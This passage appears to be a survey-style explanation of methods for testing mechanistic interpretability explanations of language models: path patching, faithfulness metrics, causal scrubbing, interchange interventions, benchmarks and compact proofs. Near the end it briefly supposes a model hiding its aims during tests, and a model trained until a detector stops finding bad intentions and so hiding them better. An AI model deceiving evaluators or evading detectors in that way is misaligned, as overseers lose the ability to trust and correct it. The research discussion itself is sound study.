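Activation patching replaces an activation with one from a chosen input rather than a random input. A researcher might run the model on the sentence about Mary and John, but insert one head's activation from a sentence with other names. If the preference for "Mary" falls, that indicates it depended on the head. The researcher can also run the model on the sentence with other names and insert the head's activation from the original. If the preference for "Mary" returns, that indicates the head's information is enough to restore it.

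Both versions mix a head's direct effect on the output with its effects through later heads. Path patching separates them by changing what a component sends along chosen paths only, and leaving everything else it influences as it was. Wang and colleagues used it to work backwards from the output:

1. They patched the direct path from each head to the output. A few heads in the last layers had large effects, and three of these became the name mover heads.
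2. They patched the paths from earlier heads to the name movers' queries, which determine where those heads attend. This identified four S-inhibition heads.
3. They patched the paths from still earlier heads to the S-inhibition heads, and found the duplicate token and induction heads.

At each step they also tested the proposed role. If name movers copy names, a name mover that attends fully to a name should make that name one of the top predictions. All three name movers did this more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

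Another test checked whether the duplicate token and induction heads pass on the repeated name or the position where it first occurred, and found that they mainly pass on the position. Patching in their outputs from sentences with altered positions reduced the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Patching in outputs from sentences with a different name in the same positions had less than 8% of that effect.

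The hypothesis that the model looks for a repeated name also predicts that it should make mistakes on new sentences that repeat both names. When the team added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability 23% of the time. The error rate was only 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, so adding a sentence was not enough to cause the errors. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing about the circuit.

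### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues ablated everything outside it. Let $F(M)$ be the full model's average logit difference and $F(C)$ the average when only the circuit $C$ is intact. $C \setminus K$ is the circuit without a set of heads $K$. They set three criteria:

| Criterion | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | $\lvert F(M)-F(C)\rvert$ is small | 0.46, so the circuit keeps 87% of the logit difference |
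| Completeness | $\lvert F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)\rvert$ is small for every $K$ within the circuit | Small for random sets and whole classes of heads, but up to 3.09 for sets chosen to make it large |
| Minimality | For every head $v$ there is some $K$ for which $\lvert F(C\setminus(K\cup\{v\}))-F(C\setminus K)\rvert$ is large | At least 1% of the original logit difference for every head |

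Faithfulness here is behavioural, since it compares only outputs. The completeness failure is serious because 3.09 is 87% of the original logit difference. Removing some sets of heads affects the circuit and the full model very differently, so the circuit must lack something that the model can use.

Faithfulness alone can favor an incomplete circuit. A smaller circuit, without the backup or negative name mover heads, had a logit difference 0.1 from the full model's, while the larger circuit's was 0.46 away. The smaller circuit was therefore more faithful, but removing random sets or whole classes of heads was enough to show that it was incomplete.

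### Redundancy and self-repair

Completeness matters because networks can have spare parts. Suppose a behaviour occurs if either head A or head B is working:

| Heads removed | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | Present |
| A | Present |
| B | Present |
| A and B | Absent |

Suppose that either of two heads, A and B, can produce a behaviour without the other. A researcher who removes one head at a time sees no effect and wrongly concludes that neither matters, although removing both would eliminate the behaviour. A faithfulness test can also miss B, because a circuit that contains only A reproduces the behaviour perfectly. A completeness test reveals that B is missing, because when A is removed from both the circuit and the full model, the circuit fails and the full model still works.

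Checking every combination is impractical for most circuits, since even 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues therefore sampled subsets or searched for damaging ones step by step, which could show that their circuit was incomplete but could not prove it complete.

GPT-2 small has this kind of redundancy. When the team removed all three name mover heads, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had taken over, and the team called the eight with the largest effect backup name movers. Four of these already behaved much like name movers before the removal, but the other four did not, including one that seemed to copy the subject of the clause. An ablation can therefore change what the remaining heads do, so the damaged network may not work the same way as the intact one.

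This self-repair makes the total effect of an ablation a poor measure of what a component normally contributes. If a head adds 2 to the logit difference, and removing it causes later heads to add 1.8 more, ablation shows an effect of only 0.2. Patching the head's direct path to the output would show the full 2, because the later heads don't receive the change. Wang and colleagues identified the name movers this way, even though removing them hardly affects the model's performance.

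They suspected that the cause was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favors networks with backup components. Dropout is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because McGrath and colleagues reported in 2023 that later layers also compensate for an ablated attention layer in language models trained without it.

### How the scores change with the method

The published score of 87% depends on many choices that could reasonably have been different. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same ablation method. They then scored the indirect-object circuit again, changing one choice at a time:

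| Change to the method | Effect on the faithfulness score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections between components instead of whole components | Much higher |
| Resample activations instead of using the mean | Lower, though not significantly so when ablating connections |
| Ablate at every token position, instead of respecting the positions that the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Calculate the mean from more sentences | Higher |
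| Calculate a percentage for each sentence and then average, instead of averaging first | Much higher |

Wang and colleagues specified particular connections at particular tokens, so the closest test of their hypothesis ablates all other connections, treating each token position separately. The median score on this test was well over 100%. A score above 100% means that the circuit favors the right name by a larger margin than the full model does, because the missing parts normally reduce that margin, so such a score is no better than 100%.

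The order of averaging matters because the full model's logit difference is small on some sentences. Suppose the full model's differences on two sentences are 5 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 4 and 1. The averages are 2.75 and 2.5, which gives a score of 91%. Scoring each sentence before averaging gives 80% and 200%, for an average of 140%.

Scores for single sentences varied widely in the real data too, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences. They recommend reporting the worst cases as well as the average.

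Some of this sensitivity arises because researchers are asking different questions. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer whose exact program they knew, in which one connection carries only the positions of the tokens. Resampling makes this connection seem unnecessary because positions are the same for every input and so remain intact, while zero ablation removes them and makes the connection seem essential. Both results are right, and the researcher has to decide whether finding the positions is part of the task. Similarly, in GPT-2 small, zero ablation is appropriate if the researcher wants the circuit to include the decision to output a name.

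*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applied statistical tests to published circuits and found that two of them were larger than necessary, since they could lose 20% of their connections with little effect. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) reports that the choice of comparison sentences can change which attention heads look necessary in the indirect-object task. Swapping the two names leaves different information intact than changing the sentence template does. A faithfulness score therefore depends on the test as well as the circuit, and scores from different tests aren't comparable.

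### Causal scrubbing

Ablating everything outside a circuit tests which parts matter but not what they compute. If the name movers had a different role from the proposed one, the score could be the same. Causal scrubbing also tests the roles, by making every replacement that should be harmless if the hypothesis is true.

Take Redwood's example of a network that receives three numbers. The hypothesis is that component A checks whether the first number is above 3, B checks whether the second is, D outputs whether at least one check succeeded, and component C doesn't matter. On the input (5, 6, 7), A's activation should then be interchangeable with its activation on (8, 0, 4), because the first number is above 3 in both. C's activation should be interchangeable with its activation on any input. The algorithm makes all such replacements together:

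1. Choose a reference input at random and start from the network's output.
2. Look at each component that feeds into the current one. If the hypothesis gives it a role, choose a random input on which that role has the same value as on the reference input. If not, choose any random input.
3. For a component without a role, use its activation on the random input. For a component with a role, repeat step 2 with the newly chosen input as its reference, and continue back to the network's input.
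4. Calculate the output from the activations assembled in this way.
5. Repeat for many reference inputs and average the loss.

The score compares this scrubbed loss with the original:

$$\text{performance recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

where $L_{\text{random}}$ is the loss when the correct answers are shuffled. If the hypothesis is right, the score should be close to 100%.

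Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that decides whether a sequence of parentheses is balanced. Two partial versions of the hypothesis recovered 88% and 84% of performance, and the full version recovered 72%. A single run of the full version could combine activations from up to 51 inputs. More specific hypotheses usually score lower because they permit more replacements, so a vague hypothesis can score well while explaining little.

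The method also helped find errors. The standard account of induction heads recovered only 35% of performance in a two-layer model. The team raised this to 86% by revising the account so that the heads could compare three consecutive tokens instead of one and receive information through additional paths.

The scores of 72% and 86% are hard to interpret. One of the method's developers later wrote that he could not tell whether such numbers indicated a mostly correct explanation with minor gaps or a basically wrong one. He also said that these results contributed to Redwood's decision to abandon interpretability research. The scores do at least show that each hypothesis left out something that affects performance.

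### When errors cancel

A hypothesis can also score highly when it leaves out several mechanisms whose effects cancel out. Suppose a main mechanism adds 3 to the logit difference, a second adds 1 and a third subtracts 1. A circuit with only the main mechanism has a logit difference of 3, the same as the full model, so its faithfulness is perfect although it lacks two of the three mechanisms. Redwood gives the negative name mover heads as a real example of this risk. An explanation that ignores them overestimates what the other heads contribute, which can hide the fact that it is missing something else.

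Errors can cancel across inputs too. A circuit that scores 50% on half the sentences and 150% on the other half averages 100%.

Causal scrubbing can also make up for a missing mechanism by reducing noise. Suppose superposition adds interference $e$ to an activation, and two components each contribute $e/2$. In the real network the two halves are always equal, so the interference has variance $\sigma^2$. If the hypothesis treats the components as separate and unimportant, the algorithm may resample them independently, and the variance falls to $\sigma^2/4 + \sigma^2/4 = \sigma^2/2$. The scrubbed network then has less interference than the real one and can perform better than it should.

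As a remedy, Redwood proposes letting an adversary add details to the hypothesis and look for additions that change the score. In the example with three mechanisms, adding the negative one would reduce the score from 100% to 67%. Causal scrubbing also can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data, since every permitted replacement for one is a permitted replacement for the other. Distinguishing them requires new data in which one occurs without the other.

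### Interchange interventions

In causal scrubbing, the prediction is that performance will stay the same. Causal abstraction allows a more demanding prediction, that the output will change to a particular new answer. The researcher writes the hypothesis as an algorithm with intermediate variables, and matches each variable to a part of the network. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if interventions on the variables and on the matching parts have the same effects. An interchange intervention tests this as follows:

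1. Choose a variable $v$ and the part of the network $Z$ that is supposed to hold it.
2. Choose a base input $b$ and a source input $s$.
3. Run the algorithm on $s$ and record $v$. Run it on $b$ with $v$ set to the recorded value, and call the output $y$.
4. Run the network on $s$ and record $Z$. Run it on $b$ with $Z$ set to the recorded activations, and call the output $\hat{y}$.
5. Repeat for $N$ pairs of inputs and count how often the outputs agree.

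The result is the interchange intervention accuracy:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}_n = y_n\right]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the outputs agree and 0 if they don't.

A common test task uses four objects in two pairs. The answer is "true" if the objects are equal within both pairs or within neither. A natural algorithm first works out whether each pair is equal, then compares the results. Suppose the base input is AABC and the source input is DEFF. Each has one equal pair, so the answer to both is "false". If the source's result for its first pair (unequal) replaces the base's, both pairs count as unequal and the answer should become "true". A network can't produce this answer by copying its output for either input. An ablation that only damages the network would be much weaker evidence.

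This comes closer to what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call explanatory faithfulness, because it tests intermediate steps as well as final outputs. But the researcher has to know where to look for each variable, and because of superposition, a variable may be spread across several neurons. Distributed alignment search, from Geiger and colleagues, therefore learns where to intervene. It applies an alignment map $\phi$ to a layer's activations, replaces some of the coordinates with those from the source input, and converts the result back with $\phi^{-1}$. Training adjusts $\phi$ to make the network's answers match the algorithm's as often as possible. In the original method, $\phi$ can only rotate or reflect the activation space, so each variable must lie in a linear subspace, a set of directions.

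### Subspace illusions

Searching for a subspace can create an effect that the network does not normally have. Makelov, Lange and Nanda described this problem in 2023. Suppose an activation has two perpendicular directions of length 1. The component along $u$ records a feature, as −1 or +1, but nothing later in the network uses it. The component along $w$ affects the output but is always 0 on normal inputs. Replacing the whole activation changes only the component along $u$, so the output stays the same.

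Now suppose the search selects $v = (u+w)/\sqrt{2}$. The base activation is $-u$ and the source activation is $+u$, so they differ by $2u$. The part of this difference along $v$ is $\sqrt{2}\,v = u + w$. Adding it to the base gives

$$-u + (u + w) = w$$

The intervention switches on the dormant direction, and the output changes. The network therefore appears to use $v$ to represent the feature, although it uses neither $v$ nor $u$ to do so.

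Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that the definition of an illusion was too broad, because it also applied to explanations that most researchers would accept. They attributed the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their subspaces. The arithmetic shows that the problem can happen, so the dispute is about how often it does and what counts as an instance. A simple warning sign in this example is that patching one direction has a large effect while patching the whole activation has none.

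### Alignment maps that fit any algorithm

A rotation is a modest search. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens when the alignment map can be any reversible function. They proved that it can then match any algorithm for a task to any network that performs the task, under four further assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
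- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some activation would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to arrange the algorithm's variables in the right order.

Because the activation still identifies the input, a flexible enough map can compute the algorithm's variables from it, whether or not the network ever does. After the intervention, the map can convert the new values into whatever activation makes the remaining layers give the required answer. The interventions can therefore succeed even if the map, rather than the network, carries out the algorithm.

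This also happened in experiments with Pythia language models of 31 to 410 million parameters. On the indirect-object task, the team tested a simple algorithm whose one variable records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. With a non-linear map, accuracy reached about 100% even in untrained models with random weights. With linear maps, accuracy in the 410-million-parameter model roughly followed the model's own ability to do the task, and approached 100% only once training had finished.

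Allowing only linear maps prevents the trivial result, but it makes every conclusion depend on the linear representation hypothesis, which does not seem to hold for every concept. On the task with two pairs, the equality variables seemed to become hard to find by the third layer with linear maps, but could be found in every layer with non-linear maps. Sutter and colleagues don't think there is a principled way to choose between these results.

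Another reply is that the theorem proves only that a suitable map exists. Finding it could require perfect knowledge of the network, and a map learned from limited data might fail on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues accept this, and one of their algorithms stayed at about 50% accuracy even with a non-linear map, probably because the map wasn't powerful enough. But they measured accuracy on inputs they had not used for training, and the random models still passed, so testing on new inputs is not enough.

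Researchers who used probes had the same problem, and their partial solutions also apply here. Researchers can report accuracy for maps of increasing complexity, or measure how much a map can memorise. Running the same search on an untrained copy of the network is a particularly direct control, because if the untrained copy scores as well, a high score is not evidence of what the network learned.

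### Whether the parts were the right ones

All these tests intervene on parts that someone has supplied. Suppose a network uses two variables, $p$ and $q$, but stores them in two neurons as $n_1 = p + q$ and $n_2 = p - q$. Later layers recover the variables and use them separately, so the output is $g(p) + h(q)$. In terms of the neurons, this is

$$g\left(\frac{n_1+n_2}{2}\right) + h\left(\frac{n_1-n_2}{2}\right)$$

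A researcher who describes the neurons in this way will predict the result of every ablation and interchange exactly, but the description doesn't show that the network handles $p$ and $q$ independently. Intervening on $p$ alone would reveal this. That requires changing both neurons by the same amount, and nobody would try it without already suspecting that $p$ was a meaningful part.

Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* acknowledges this limit for causal abstraction, noting that researchers may miss structure that is there if they test the wrong matches between variables and parts. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) adds that interpretability studies often don't explicitly define their basic causal units. A learned alignment map widens the choice of parts, and could find $p$ and $q$ in this example with a simple rotation. But a wider choice also makes it easier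 to find parts that pass, and an intervention can't determine how wide the choice should be.

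## Testing against known answers, proofs and practical tasks

Researchers can check whether a method picks out the right parts by running it on a network whose parts they already know. Tracr, a compiler from Google DeepMind, produces such networks by converting short programs directly into transformer weights. The programs are written in a language whose operations match those of a transformer. Because the weights are compiled rather than trained, researchers know which attention head or MLP layer carries out each step.

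Compiled weights are much tidier than trained ones. *InterpBench* (2024) therefore trains networks to follow Tracr's circuits. Training applies the same interchange interventions to the program and the network, and adjusts the network's weights until both give the same answers. It also penalises any influence from parts outside the intended circuit. The benchmark has 85 of these networks, plus one that follows a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit.

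Finding the circuit in such a network is an easy test, and a method that passes it could still fail on an ordinary network, where a mechanism may be spread across many heads.

### Whether success carries over to trained networks

In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested the same circuit-finding methods on networks with known and unknown circuits. For the indirect-object task, they trained a network with a known circuit and measured how well each method's importance scores separated the circuit's connections from the rest. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a random connection from the circuit scores higher than a random one from outside it, so guessing gives about 0.5. For GPT-2 small, whose true circuit is unknown, they measured how much the behaviour of the circuits found by each method differed from the full model's.

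| Method | Known circuit: AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2 small: distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Patching each connection in turn | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Gradient estimate, mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Gradient estimate, patching from a chosen input | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| The same, averaging gradients at several points | 0.81 | 0.03 |

Patching each connection in turn did best on GPT-2 but did worse than random scores on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest its results were uneven because the method is slow, so they ran it on fewer examples, and because it tests each connection alone, which may not predict what happens when many change together.

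The two columns measure different things, since a circuit can reproduce a model's behaviour with the wrong connections. One known network is also very little evidence, and the 0.44 for random scores suggests some noise. Even so, a good result on a built network seems to be weak evidence of a good result on a trained one, and vice versa.

### Leaderboards for circuits

MIB's main purpose is to compare methods on ordinary models under fixed conditions. It covers indirect objects, arithmetic and two sets of multiple-choice questions, in four models from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. Everyone uses the same pairs of inputs for patching, and the final test set is hidden. To avoid rewarding a lucky choice of circuit size, the benchmark averages faithfulness $f$ over circuits $C_k$ that contain different shares $k$ of the model's connections:

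$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 \lvert 1 - f(C_k)\rvert\,dk$$

CPR, the performance ratio, is higher for circuits that do the task well. CMD, the distance used for GPT-2 above, is lowest when circuits behave like the model. A circuit with a faithfulness of 1.5 therefore raises CPR but counts as an error of 0.5 in CMD.

This difference can decide which method looks best. On the indirect-object task in Gemma-2-2B, one standard method has a CPR of 3.20, so on average its circuits overshoot the model's result by a factor of about three. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) compared its own method with a recent alternative, Matryoshka Attribution, which had the higher CPR on MIB but did worse on distance. Most of Matryoshka Attribution's lead in CPR came from overshoot.

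*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition on MIB in which three teams entered eight circuit methods. There was no overall winner. Combining several methods gave the best CPR scores, while discarding connections whose estimated effect changed sign between samples gave the best distance scores. In January 2026, Arora and colleagues reported that their way of estimating contributions had the best distance score on three of five Llama 3.1 tasks and the second-best on the other two.

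### Finding a variable that may not exist

MIB also tests whether methods can find a particular variable inside a model. For example, adding 17 and 25 requires carrying a one, while adding 30 and 47 does not. If a method has found where the model stores the carry, inserting that part of the second run into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. The percentages below show how often such interventions had the predicted effect in Gemma-2-2B, averaged over layers:

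| Parts replaced | Continent of a city | Position of the right answer | Carry in addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions from distributed alignment search | 75% | 77% | 31% |
| Selected single dimensions | 66% | 63% | 33% |
| Selected SAE latents | 64% | 51% | 32% |
| The whole activation | 48% | 44% | 29% |

Distributed alignment search has an advantage because it fits its directions to the variable, while the other methods only choose among existing parts. The finding that SAE latents were no better than single dimensions is more informative.

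The results for the carry are at chance. Gemma may not use a carry, or it may store one in a form that these methods can't find. On a compiled network, the same failure would be clear evidence against the methods.

A later entry to the competition added non-linear steps to the training of distributed alignment search. For the continent variable in Llama 3.1, this raised the average score from 75% to about 84%. Arad and colleagues ask for more controls, citing Sutter and colleagues' results on flexible alignment maps. A simpler version of the entry did about as well, so the full version's extra flexibility is less likely to explain the gain.

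### Known answers for dictionaries

*SAEBench* (2025) compares sparse autoencoders on several tests, including automatic descriptions, feature absorption, finding a concept with a few latents, and making a model unlearn something. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so all these scores are proxies, as *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) calls them.

In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue that benchmarks of this kind are too noisy to show whether one SAE design improves on another. They instead generate artificial activations from known features, some of which are correlated or arranged in hierarchies. Each feature is a direction by construction, which is the assumption SAEs are built on, so a design that fails here is unlikely to work on a real model.

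Passing is weaker evidence, because real activations may not fit the assumption. But the artificial data reproduce several problems known from SAEs trained on real activations, including the weak correlation between reconstruction quality and latent quality. They also revealed a new problem, in which an SAE design called Matching Pursuit improved its reconstruction by exploiting interference between features, without learning the features themselves.

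*Sparse Transformer* (2026) provides a working language model with known units, its sparse neurons, which can be used to check what SAEs and transcoders recover. This test is closer to the real problem than one on artificial data, but the results may not carry over to dense models.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

A proof can cover every possible input, unlike the tests so far, which all use a sample. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one attention head and no MLP layer, and their average accuracy was 99.92%.

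The head attends about 3.4 times as much to a number as to the number one below it, and then copies what it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

The team turned this explanation into programs that calculate a lower bound on a model's accuracy from its weights. For each program, they proved that the bound never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights. They measured a proof's length by how much computation the program needs.

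Two extreme cases show why a proof's length and the tightness of its bound both matter. Running the model on all 16.8 million possible inputs gives its exact accuracy, but this takes a lot of computation and requires no understanding of the model. A program that always returns zero as the lower bound on accuracy is very short and never wrong, but useless. An explanation of the model is valuable if it makes it possible to prove a high bound with little computation.

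An explanation of how a model works can let a proof cover many inputs with one check. This model has only one attention layer, so the team could prove that it handles an input correctly if it correctly handles certain related inputs with at most three distinct numbers. According to the explanation, attention to a number also hardly depends on which number comes last, so a proof can treat many last numbers together. Wherever the explanation leaves something out, the proof assumes the worst-case value. The less the explanation leaves out, the less these assumptions weaken the proven result.

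| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| Separate the model's paths and check combinations of three numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| The same, without a better method of bounding sums | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |

The last two rows show how extra knowledge can improve a bound with the same amount of computation. Suppose a proof needs the lowest possible value of $f(x,y) + g(y,z)$. When $y = 1$, $f$ is 0 and $g$ is 10. When $y = 2$, $f$ is 10 and $g$ is 0. The sum is always 10, but minimising each function separately gives a bound of 0, because it uses a different $y$ for each. If the researcher knows that $g$ depends mainly on $y$, they can move the average of $g$ over $z$ into $f$ before minimising, which gives a bound of 10. Gross and colleagues knew from their explanation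 which quantities hardly varied, so they knew where this would help.

Proofs of the same length also gave higher bounds when the explanation fit the model better. According to the explanation, attention depends only on the size of each number, which was closer to true in some models than in others.

A high bound holds for the model whether or not the reader accepts the explanation. If the proof is also short, the explanation must have captured real structure. A low bound is harder to interpret. The full explanation guaranteed only 70% accuracy for models that are almost always right, although its main claims seem to be correct.

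### Small errors in the worst case

Much of this gap comes from what Gross and colleagues call structureless error, the small remainders that the explanation doesn't account for. The model's attention scores come from a product of four matrices. Replacing the whole product with a simple approximation causes only a small error. Approximating each matrix separately takes less computation, but the proof must then allow for the worst way the four errors could combine. The resulting estimate was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the bound useless.

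The same thing can happen with simple addition. If 100 components each have an error of 0.1 in a random direction, the total error is typically about 1, but in the worst case it is 10. If the right answer leads by 5, the model will almost never make a mistake, but a proof that has to allow for the worst case can't guarantee this. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors don't build up. They suggest that future work could estimate the typical case instead, which would give up the guarantee.

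### Attempts to scale the method

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for evaluating mechanistic explanations from any source, and researchers have since applied them to networks that learn group operations. But someone had to write each proof by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines a way to generate proofs from a crosscoder, the type of dictionary that shares its latents across layers. The bound on the error at layer $l$ is

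$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + t_l$$

where $K_l$ is the most that the layer can magnify a difference and $t_l$ is the error that the crosscoder adds there. If $K_l$ were 2 in every layer, an initial error of 0.01 could grow to about 10 after ten layers.

In a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories, the bounds were informative for single MLP layers but not for the whole model. Part of $t_l$ comes from several features acting on the same neuron. The team trained crosscoders to reduce this overlap and raised the strongest feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30% to 60%, with almost no loss in reconstruction quality. The team still considers the errors too large for the proofs to be practical on large models.

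Other researchers prove narrower claims with verifiers, programs that can check a property for every point in a continuous region. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) look for circuits in image classifiers whose outputs stay within a fixed distance of the full network's output for all small changes to an image. They report that even tiny changes can push the outputs of circuits found by sampling beyond that distance.

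They also separate several meanings of a "minimal" circuit. Suppose a network should output $x_2$, and a circuit combines $x_2$ with two copies of $x_1$ using exclusive-or, which gives 1 if its two inputs differ. The circuit is minimal in the sense that removing any one part breaks it, but removing both copies of $x_1$ leaves the right answer because they cancel each other out.

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) uses verifiers to bound the gap between the output of an SAE or transcoder and what it is supposed to reproduce when words are replaced with synonyms. For GPT-2, the gap was larger in later layers. Retraining one SAE with the verifier in mind cut the bound by about 90%, but only two or three of the 20 most active latents were certain to stay in the top 20.

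The dictionary may not cause all of that instability, since replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's own prediction 21% of the time. The verifiers also can't yet handle a whole language model, so Ladner and Althoff checked each layer on its own.

### Comparisons with simple baselines

A practical test checks whether an interpretability method does a job better than a simpler alternative. In AxBench, a 2025 benchmark for steering, SAEs performed poorly against simple baselines. Mueller and colleagues consider this consistent with their own results. In March 2025, Google DeepMind announced that it was giving SAE research lower priority. According to AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), DeepMind had found SAEs worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

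An SAE with accurate latents could still lose to a baseline such as a linear probe. The probe learns from labelled examples of the exact concept it has to detect, and it can use the whole activation, including whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. Losing therefore shows only that the SAE is not the best tool for that job.

Outperforming other methods on a practical task is also weak evidence that a method has identified the model's mechanism. A probe for harmful intent, for example, could do well by detecting aggressive wording. Similarly, engineers can often change a model's behaviour by rewriting its prompt, without knowing what happens inside the model.

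A correct mechanism may also have no immediate use. The account of how GPT-2 small picks an indirect object could be right without helping anyone make a model safer. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding and testing circuits, reports several scores separately because a circuit that reproduces a model's behaviour does not necessarily perform well in an application.

Practical tests are most useful for checking claims about usefulness. If a developer proposes SAEs as a monitor for harmful requests, comparing them with a probe directly tests how well they do that job. The result may not hold for new kinds of requests, where knowing the mechanism could help.

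### The dispute over complete understanding

AI Frontiers argues that complete mechanistic accounts of large models are probably unattainable. A modern model's weights take up terabytes, while a person can keep perhaps a paragraph in mind. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, the model could probably have been far smaller. A short explanation will therefore leave out rare cases, where safety problems often arise.

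One reply to the critics is that an explanation can be longer than a paragraph, since engineers work on programs too long to memorise by looking up the part they need. This addresses the objection about length but not the one about rare cases, because the engineer has to know which part matters. The proofs for the four-number task give the critics some support, because shorter proofs guaranteed much less even for a one-layer transformer.

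The article recommends studying patterns across many neurons instead, an approach its author helped develop. It describes the practical returns from mechanistic interpretability so far as "roughly nonexistent". The article appeared in May 2025, before OpenAI published its small circuits from weight-sparse models.

Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind were less sceptical in "A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability" (2025). Barez and colleagues associate pragmatic interpretability with proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for a real safety problem. Proxy tasks are attractive because they give quick feedback. Someone who builds a detector soon finds out whether it beats a probe, whereas someone who describes a circuit may never learn whether the description was useful.

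Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defended the goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Two models can behave identically for different reasons, for example if one is honest and the other is hiding its aims during tests. Gao thinks understanding their mechanisms would make them much easier to tell apart. He also expects future models to be very different from current ones, and developers who know why a safety method works have a better chance of noticing when it is about to fail.

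Gao argues that ambitious research does get feedback. Researchers can replace a model's activations with the ones an explanation predicts, or apply causal scrubbing to a circuit, and measure how much performance falls. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest of these measures. Gao takes this to mean that there is plenty of progress left to measure, though a sceptic could conclude that the goal is out of reach.

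As evidence of progress, Gao points out that the indirect-object circuit needed over two dozen whole attention heads, while OpenAI's sparse models do tasks of similar complexity with about half a dozen neurons and attention channels. He accepts that using specially trained models complicates the comparison, and guesses that the method could be extended to existing models.

A commenter on Gao's post objected to the goal, arguing that answering even one question about a model with certainty requires knowing the whole network, since any other part might change the answer. If good but uncertain arguments are enough, the commenter sees little difference between the approach and pragmatic research. Self-repair and negative heads make even those arguments difficult in practice.

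Another commenter replied that pragmatic methods can ultimately achieve less. If developers train a model until a detector stops finding bad intentions, they may get a model that hides them better. A deeper understanding might let developers fix the cause, and it could be harder for a model to evade. This commenter calls the research promising if it could produce useful results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. The first commenter wants ambitious research to continue alongside other approaches, and suspects that the two sides mostly agree about what to do next.

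## When different explanations pass the same tests

Testing an explanation shows whether it passes, but seldom whether a different explanation would pass too. Statisticians call a model identifiable if data can single out one set of values for its parameters. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to explanations, calling an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets a fixed set of criteria. If two conflicting explanations both meet the criteria, researchers can't use those criteria to tell which is right.

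### How two explanations can differ

Two researchers could disagree about which neurons in a small network compute exclusive-or (XOR), a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One might find four neurons that give all the right answers without the rest of the network, and the other might find a different four that do the same.

Two researchers could also agree on the neurons but disagree about the algorithm. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are off, 0.5 when one is on and 1.2 when both are on. A researcher who counts anything above 0.2 as "on" will read the neuron as OR, while one who uses a threshold of 1 will read it as AND. Either reading could be part of a complete explanation of how the network computes XOR, because many combinations of gates produce XOR, including "(A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B)" and "(A AND NOT B) OR (B AND NOT A)".

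Other differences are only in notation. "At least one input is on" means the same as "the inputs are not both off". Similarly, a researcher can describe an attention head as applying $W_V$ and then $W_O$, or as applying the single matrix $W_O W_V$. Such descriptions make the same predictions, so nobody needs to choose between them.

### Counting explanations in tiny networks

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR. It was small enough for them to check every possible circuit, and 85 gave the right answer on all the test data. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates, requiring each neuron's value to follow from the values of the neurons that feed it. The circuits had about 536 such readings each on average, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations.

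They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching the network for neurons that could hold each algorithm's intermediate variables. They found 159 placements with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

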